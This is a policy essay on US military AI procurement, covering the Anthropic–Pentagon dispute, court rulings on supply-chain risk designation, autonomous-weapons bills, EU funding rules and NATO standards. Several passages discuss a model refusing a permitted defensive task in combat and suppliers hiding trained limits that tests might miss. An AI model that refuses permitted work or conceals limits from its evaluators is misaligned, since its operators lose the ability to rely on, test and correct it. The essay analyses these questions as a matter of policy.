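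Critics object that such limits restate existing law. Procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman noted that OpenAI's published terms give it no free-standing right to forbid an otherwise lawful use. A term that adopts Directive 3000.09's requirement for human control also allows the autonomous weapons that the directive permits after review. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later revision of the directive would not loosen the contract's limit. Even so, the limit would be no stricter than the 2023 directive.

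Amodei was harsher in an internal memo of 27 February that The Information published, calling the safety measures that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day his own company lost its largest defence customer. OpenAI has kept some control beyond the contract wording, since it runs the model only in the cloud, applies its own filters and involves cleared staff. Those measures might catch misuse that a usage policy alone would miss, if the staff can see enough of the classified work.

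A former Google DeepMind employee has drafted a Red Line and Oversight Framework. Its title rightly pairs the two, because someone has to check whether the military keeps to a ban, and a supplier usually can't do this on a classified network. An inspector with a security clearance who reports outside the chain of command could compare the logs with the contract and tell the supplier only whether the military had breached it.

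### The case for leaving the decision to the government

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can investigate the Pentagon or cut its budget, but neither chooses the head of an AI company. The limits in dispute may seem reasonable, but the next supplier's might not be. A company could refuse to let its model help defend a particular ally, or change its policy after a new investor arrives. On this view, the Pentagon cannot let each supplier decide which lawful operations may use its product. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Michael, who welcomed the D.C. ruling because it kept private companies from inserting "their opinions in the chain of command".

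A model's refusal in combat can be dangerous whoever is right about the ethics. Suppose a ship's defence software uses a general-purpose model to combine sensor reports. Missiles are thirty seconds away, and the model treats the request as autonomous killing and refuses. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared such a system might "fail to engage", because Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contract limits through training. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, adds in its brief that a supplier's power to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage (summarised in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

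This is a strong argument against putting a model with unpredictable refusals into a ship's defences, but a weaker one for banning the model from a contractor's logistics work. The government conceded in the California case that Claude is technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, and other developers also train their models to refuse requests. The Pentagon can also measure a model's refusal rate before deploying it.

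Michael's original memorandum raised the more alarming possibility that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The Pentagon later dropped this claim. According to Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the government was instead relying on a fear that its tests might miss hidden limits in future versions. That fear has some basis, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. But it applies to every supplier of large models, and nobody presented evidence that Anthropic had hidden a limit.

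### The case for letting suppliers set limits

A developer sees its model fail in ways that a customer may not discover until much later. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals were based on knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how it runs operations. An air force would want an engine maker to warn it if an engine would stall above a certain altitude. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" has less reason to volunteer such a warning, since the term excludes no lawful use.

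The developer's knowledge does not settle the matter, because the Pentagon knows its missions better and can run its own tests. This argument would also lapse if a future Claude proved reliable enough for autonomous warfare, because the reason Amodei gave for limiting that use would no longer apply. The surveillance limit rests much more on the state of the law. Anthropic withheld its product from a use that the law did not yet adequately cover. But a company's policy protects people only from that company's model.

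Anthropic has a stronger claim to decline a sale. It did not try to stop the Pentagon from buying elsewhere, and it offered to help with the transition. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors. Henderson described the choice the majority leaves such a contractor: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". At the hearing in May, she called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

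On the evidence so far, neither side needed the designation to protect its legitimate interests. By refusing to buy a product with limits it disliked, the Pentagon could keep sole authority over military operations, while Anthropic would keep its limits and lose the contract. The Pentagon's best reply is that Claude also reached it inside other firms' products, so ending one contract would not remove it. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum did not give this reason and that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors. A specific ban on Claude in products for combat systems would have dealt with much of the problem.

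None of this shows that a supplier should decide what a military may do. A supplier's limit lasts only as long as the military lacks a good alternative, and seven other companies had agreed to lawful operational use by May. A law against mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons would apply to every supplier's model, and several bills prompted by the dispute are before Congress.

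### How much these two limits bear on global catastrophe

Anthropic's limits do almost nothing to block the best-supported path to catastrophe. They allowed Claude to be used for intelligence and decision support, and the company did not object to targeting tools in which a person gives the order. For example, an officer who struck a nuclear warning radar on Claude's advice would not have broken the usage policy.

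The policy also allowed offensive cyber operations. An AI agent entering a nuclear command network by mistake would probably not count as lethal autonomous warfare, so the limit on such warfare would not cover one of the more plausible ways an agent could start a crisis.

The ban on lethal autonomous warfare matters more for swarms and automated launch. It would stop the Pentagon from letting Claude pick and attack targets across a large force without human involvement, or decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. But the United States has already promised to keep a human in that decision, and a drone swarm can run on small vision models from other suppliers. The ban would probably do more to prevent mistaken killings on a smaller scale.

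Anthropic's surveillance limit protects only Americans. A supplier worried mainly about governments using surveillance to choose victims for mass killing would want the limit to protect every population.

Other limits in Claude are more directly relevant to catastrophic risk. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic has blocked the model from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic and the Pentagon were not disputing these refusals, but the court's reasoning could apply to them.

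### What the rulings mean for trained safety limits

In the D.C. majority's reading, a supplier that trains a model to refuse tasks manipulates the model's design, whatever the reason for the refusal. A refusal to design a pathogen therefore fits the same definition as a refusal to run autonomous weapons. The secretary would still have to find that excluding the product is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure would be enough. A court would probably examine that finding more closely if the supplier's limit enforced a weapons treaty.

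The California ruling gives suppliers limited protection. Lin's reading of "adversary" protects a supplier from designation under section 3252, but the Pentagon can use section 4713 instead. All petitions against section 4713 designations go to the D.C. Circuit, so another supplier cannot seek a more favorable reading from a different appeals court. Only the full D.C. Circuit, the Supreme Court or Congress can change the rule. Lin's findings on free speech could still help a supplier if officials openly say they are punishing it for its views and the court reads the facts as she did.

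The ruling may make suppliers less willing to build in limits, or at least to talk about them. In a brief quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the former officials argued that no company can keep its promise of safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". No supplier is publicly known to have removed a safeguard because of the ruling yet. A supplier might respond by hiding its limits, which would be worse for both sides because the refusals most likely to occur in combat are those the buyer does not know about.

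The more sensible response is to write trained limits into the specification. The supplier would list what the model will not do, the military would accept or reject each item before signing, and testers would check that the model performs the remaining tasks. They could count each refusal of a permitted task as a failure and hold the model to a numerical limit on such failures. When the model refuses a task, the system should alert the operator at once and hand the task to a person or a simpler program. In a ship's defences, where there may be no time for a handover, the military should keep a general-purpose model out of the firing decision.

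A designation would still be possible with an agreed list, because under the majority's reading the supplier would still be manipulating the product. But the Pentagon would find it much harder to claim surprise at a limit it had tested and accepted, or to show that it had no less intrusive option than exclusion. The list would also make the refusals that matter most for preventing catastrophe explicit obligations of the supplier. A later "any lawful use" term could then remove them only if someone in the Pentagon asked for their removal and signed the request.

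## Laws, funding conditions and allied standards that bind every purchase

A limit that the Pentagon and one supplier agree on lasts only as long as their contract, and officials can leave it out of the next one. Statutes, conditions on public money and standards shared by allies can cover many purchases, though each has its own exemptions.

### How a law reaches a contract

Congress can bar the Pentagon from a particular use of AI, even if the Pentagon's contracts allow it. Congress can also prohibit spending on that use. An official who spends funds despite a funding ban can violate the Antideficiency Act, which carries criminal penalties for knowing and wilful violations.

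A third method is to order the Pentagon to put a mandatory clause in its procurement regulations. If a contracting officer omits the clause, a court may read it into the contract. Lawyers call this the Christian doctrine, after a 1963 case in which the Court of Claims added a missing termination clause to an Army housing contract. The doctrine covers only mandatory clauses that express a significant procurement policy. It probably would not apply to other transaction agreements, which fall outside most procurement regulations.

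Congress can also remove clauses. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reports that section 803 of the House's defence bill would limit which contract clauses apply to commercial products. Developers usually sell general-purpose models as commercial products, so the section could keep some AI clauses out of those contracts.

### The Senate committee's rules on human judgement

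The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 contains rules for autonomous weapons and military AI, including the ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The committee approved the draft 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The rules largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted them. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

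The draft keeps the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Directive 3000.09. It also requires that operators be able to supervise a system and to intervene or end its attack, which are features a buyer could specify.

The system must also have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. The radar-hunting drone could not meet this requirement once jamming had cut its link. A timer could still end its mission, but it would not give anyone manual control.

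The committee took large parts of its text from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). Kelly's version requires manual control only "when appropriate given system design", and all its design features only "to the maximum extent practicable". The maker of a drone that flies without a communications link could cite both phrases to justify omitting manual control. If the final act contains similar wording, the Pentagon will largely decide how much of the rule applies to each weapon.

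The committee's draft also requires that controllers receive adequate monitoring data and that the system record its target selection data and logic. The data could include the images the drone took and the label it gave each object. The logic of a neural network is harder to record, but a contract could define it as the model version, the score for each possible target and the mission limits in force. The contract should require the drone to transmit these records before impact, because the explosion will destroy anything stored on board.

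The draft would write the directive's senior review into law, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish the review by memo, as a deputy secretary did with the 1 per cent rule for cluster munitions.

According to Bloomberg Law, the draft also bans lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" and using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The word "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon to decide what the first ban forbids, even though the ban looks like a red line.

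### More duties for a shrinking test office

The draft requires the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation to ensure that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions and against opponents who adapt. The office is independent of the programmes that develop the weapons. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut its funding by two-thirds, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already reduced its staff from 94 to 46 in May 2025.

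The defence act can assign the office this work but cannot fund it, because the money comes from separate appropriations acts. Congress could therefore pass the rule without funding the staff to carry it out. An overstretched office would have to delay weapons or rely on the armed services' own test results. Because the Pentagon is trying to deploy new models within 30 days, the office would probably rely on the services' results.

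The House bill would provide for a central inventory of test facilities across the country and authority to create regional test hubs, according to the House Armed Services Committee's summary of the draft. More test ranges would be useful, but the Pentagon would still need independent staff to decide what counts as a pass.

The Senate draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Kelly's bill has a detailed version, modelled on aviation safety reporting. It would cover any case in which a system selects a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fires, so the mislabelled airliner in the air-defence example might count. Operators could report concerns without fear of reprisal, and congressional committees would receive a classified briefing twice a year. The House programme would cover problems in development, testing and procurement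 as well as in operation, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

### The Kelly, Schiff and Slotkin bills

Kelly's bill would bar the Pentagon from fielding a weapon that selects and attacks targets "without human supervision" until the director of the test office certified it, after tests that included deliberate attempts to deceive or jam the weapon. The certification would have to cover retesting after any significant software update or change of environment. The bill's weakness is the phrase "without human supervision", because a service might avoid certification by assigning one person to watch 500 drones.

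The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would limit each weapon's targets, area and time of operation, and the weapon could not expand those limits without explicit human authorisation. The Pentagon's AI office would have to turn the department's ethical principles into "concrete, testable requirements". Testing would be mandatory "regardless of the acquisition pathway", so it would also cover prototypes that the Pentagon buys through other transaction agreements.

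Schiff's bill would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, defined as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. This commander is supposed to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" but could be a general far from the operation who may never see the target. An officer closer to the operation would be easier to hold responsible for a particular decision.

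The bill has serious drafting problems. About a year after enactment, the Pentagon would have to stop using any system it could not confirm as compliant, yet the plan it must send to Congress for such a system can include a justification for "continued use". The bill's rules on design, senior review and prohibited uses also do not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A Pentagon lawyer could cite that exemption to protect an AI agent that searches Americans' data, although the list of prohibited uses is meant to stop such searches.

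Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act is shorter and closer to a list of red lines. It would restrict lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance of Americans and the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons. Such bans are easier for the public to understand than Schiff's requirements, but engineers would have less to test.

The table compares the committee's text with the two more detailed bills.

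| Subject | Committee text | Kelly's bill | Schiff's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Makes the existing senior review law | Test office certifies weapons that act without supervision | Senior officials approve most autonomous weapons before development and before fielding |
| Loss of control | Fail-safe manual control | Fail-safe manual control, if it suits the design | An uncrewed weapon that loses its link may not attack targets nobody selected beforehand |
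| Records | Target selection data and logic | The same, plus operators' actions | The same as Kelly's, plus the accountable commander |
| Incidents | Repository that includes near misses | Repository that includes near misses | Repository that does not mention near misses |
| People in the United States | Ban on monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting | No specific ban | Detailed limits on profiling, location tracking and bought data |

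Schiff's rule on lost links is more permissive than it looks, because it covers only "general classes or specific types of targets" that an operator has not selected. A drone that an operator has told to attack any radar of a certain model may arguably continue after jamming cuts the link.

### Cyber agents, suppliers and escalation

Neither Kelly's nor Schiff's bill requires anyone to assess how a nuclear-armed opponent would interpret an attack, or limits how many approved weapons a commander may launch together. The bills also do little about AI agents that break into networks, because Kelly's defines force as "kinetic" and Schiff's exempts cyber capabilities from most of its provisions.

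Section 1604 of the committee's draft, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), contains a stronger rule for some cyber operations. It would let the Pentagon hire companies to gain and keep access to networks, but cleared government staff would have to be present at all times, and the Pentagon would have to notify Congress within 48 hours of the start and the end of each operation. The section does not mention AI, but a company that used an AI agent for this work would have to follow the same rules. Agents that the military runs itself would not be covered. The draft has a separate section for those, titled "Security standards and framework for Department of Defense agents", right after one on using agents "at scale and speed".

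Congress could also place duties directly on suppliers. The bill text published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) defines a "covered contractor" as a firm that develops or provides a frontier model (one of the most capable) to the Pentagon. Its definition of a "covered incident" starts with theft. A duty based on these definitions would apply to the model's developer even if a reseller signed the contract, as long as the developer's own agreement counted as a covered contract. That would solve a problem with GSA's clause, which exempts subcontractors that do not handle government data.

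The committee's draft has a section that sounds narrower, on "insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance" for large AI contractors. Insider threats include an employee who steals a model's weights or secretly changes its behaviour. A reporting duty limited to such cases would miss a well-meaning update that makes a targeting model recommend protected sites. Another section covers biosecurity requirements for buying AI models, a subject that bears much more directly on global catastrophe than most of the rules on weapons.

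### The defence act in December 2026

None of these bills is law. Both armed services committees reported their versions of the defence act on 15 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, with 46 against and 50 in favour, short of the 60 needed.

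By mid-November, the two chambers had no agreed text. The act had become tied to a dispute over defence spending, and Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle both "at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Lawmakers had until 11 December to avoid a government shutdown and had few working days left, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request*. There is no sign that they had finished by early December.

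If Congress does not pass the act before its term ends in early January, the bills expire and members must reintroduce them. Democrats were set to control both chambers of the next Congress, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Because Democrats wrote most of the proposals, delay could lead to stricter rules. But President Trump could veto them, and the Pentagon would keep buying AI under its own policies in the meantime.

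### Rules for intelligence agencies and the 2024 list of banned uses

Congress addressed intelligence agencies' use of AI in sections 6602 and 6603 of the fiscal 2026 defence act. Some of these agencies, including the National Security Agency, belong to the Pentagon. Rules for intelligence agencies matter for targeting because an agency may find the object that a military unit later attacks, but they do not control what the unit does with the information.

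A framework issued with President Joe Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 was meant to give all national security agencies one list of prohibited AI uses. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to remove a human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Although it was a list of prohibitions, it allowed agencies to use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if they had tested it rigorously and trained staff took responsibility for the result.

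It is unclear how much of the list still applies. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, but this did not by itself cancel the memorandum. His own memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, set new policy for national security AI. Schiff's bill borrows several of the 2024 prohibitions, in some places almost word for word. If the bill became law, they would stay in force when a new president took office.

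### European money and the AI Act's military exemption

The European Defence Fund has about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027 to pay for joint research and development by companies in several European Union member states. Its founding regulation excludes from funding "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage targets in strikes against humans. Projects go through an ethics check, and the European Commission can refuse or withdraw support.

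The rule binds any company that wants the grant. But it requires only that control be possible, so a drone might qualify if it had an override that its operators rarely had time to use. It also applies only to strikes against humans, so the radar-hunting drone could receive money even though it might kill the radar's crew. And a government can still pay for an excluded weapon out of its own budget.

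Later EU grant programmes, including the 2023 scheme for joint purchases and the €1.5 billion European Defence Industry Programme of 2025, appear to have kept the exclusion. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies to SAFE, a 2025 scheme that can lend governments up to €150 billion for defence purchases, including drones and AI. SAFE is almost nineteen times the size of the European Defence Fund, so an exclusion that covered only grants would not apply to most of the EU's new defence money.

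The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems that companies sell, or governments use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not fill this gap. If a ministry lends a military system to the police, the exemption ends for that use.

The word "exclusively" matters for general-purpose models. A developer that sells its model to European civilians must meet the Act's duties even if an army also buys it. For the most capable models, these duties include assessing and reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents, which indirectly benefits the army. A version built only for a defence ministry probably falls outside the Act, even though the changes made for the ministry may be the ones that most need testing.

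### What allies have signed

NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and reduction of bias. In 2022, NATO set up a review board to help turn them into a certification standard, and its revised strategy of 2024 called for shared testing across the alliance. A NATO standard could let one ally use another's test results. But each member decides whether to adopt the standard, and a certificate for a targeting tool would still have to state the operating conditions under which the results hold.

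NATO also buys AI systems itself. In March 2025 it bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for its operational command, about six months after defining the requirement. NATO has not disclosed whether or how the six principles affected the purchase.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding. Almost 60 states support it, but China and Russia do not. Endorsing states promise legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. They also promise that military AI will have "explicit, well-defined uses", which is hard to reconcile with the "any lawful use" terms that the Pentagon now requires.

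Support for the commitments made at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has fallen. About 60 states, including the United States and China, backed the call to action at the first summit in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the document from the second summit in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles on human responsibility, risk assessment, testing and training. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

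### Whether purchasing rules could spread

EU product rules often spread because companies find it cheaper to make one version for every market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Allenhöfer relies on a similar mechanism when he argues that manufacturers would extend the criteria of several large buyers to their whole product range.

According to Bradford, the Brussels effect needs a large market, regulators able to enforce strict rules, customers who cannot easily move elsewhere, and a product that is costly to split into versions. European defence ministries meet these conditions only in part. EU members spent about €343 billion on defence in 2024, roughly a third of the $1.15 trillion in the House's bill for fiscal 2027. They also mostly buy separately, and a US supplier that disliked their terms could forgo their orders more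 easily than a carmaker could forgo European drivers.

AI suppliers can also make separate versions fairly cheaply. Anthropic already had different models and usage policies for civilian and national security customers. The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives suppliers another reason to keep the versions separate, because a model trained to refuse a task for European buyers could expose its developer to a supply chain risk designation in the United States. A European ban on a particular use would therefore probably affect only the European version.

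Requirements for evidence are more likely than bans to spread from one buyer to another. A company that builds complete logs, traces its training data and keeps old versions available for one ministry has little reason to remove those features for another. These features do not restrict how an American commander uses the product, and they help engineers fix faults. If NATO members asked for the same records and test formats, suppliers would save money by meeting the standard once. Bans could still deter some manufacturers, as the stigma around cluster munitions deterred Textron, though the Pentagon later found another producer.

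Classified programmes are a harder problem because neither foreign buyers nor the public can see whether they follow a shared standard. Kelly's classified briefings and Schiff's twice-yearly list of non-compliant systems would still give cleared members of Congress some of the information they need. But both rely on the Pentagon to report its own failures, so an inspector outside the programme should be able to check the logs.

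Directive 3000.09 already allows waivers in urgent cases, and a law that allowed none might be repealed or ignored in wartime. Congress could allow a waiver only for a named system and a fixed period, such as 90 days, and require the official who signs it to send the reasons to the defence committees within 48 hours. The bans that matter most for preventing a global catastrophe should have no waiver.
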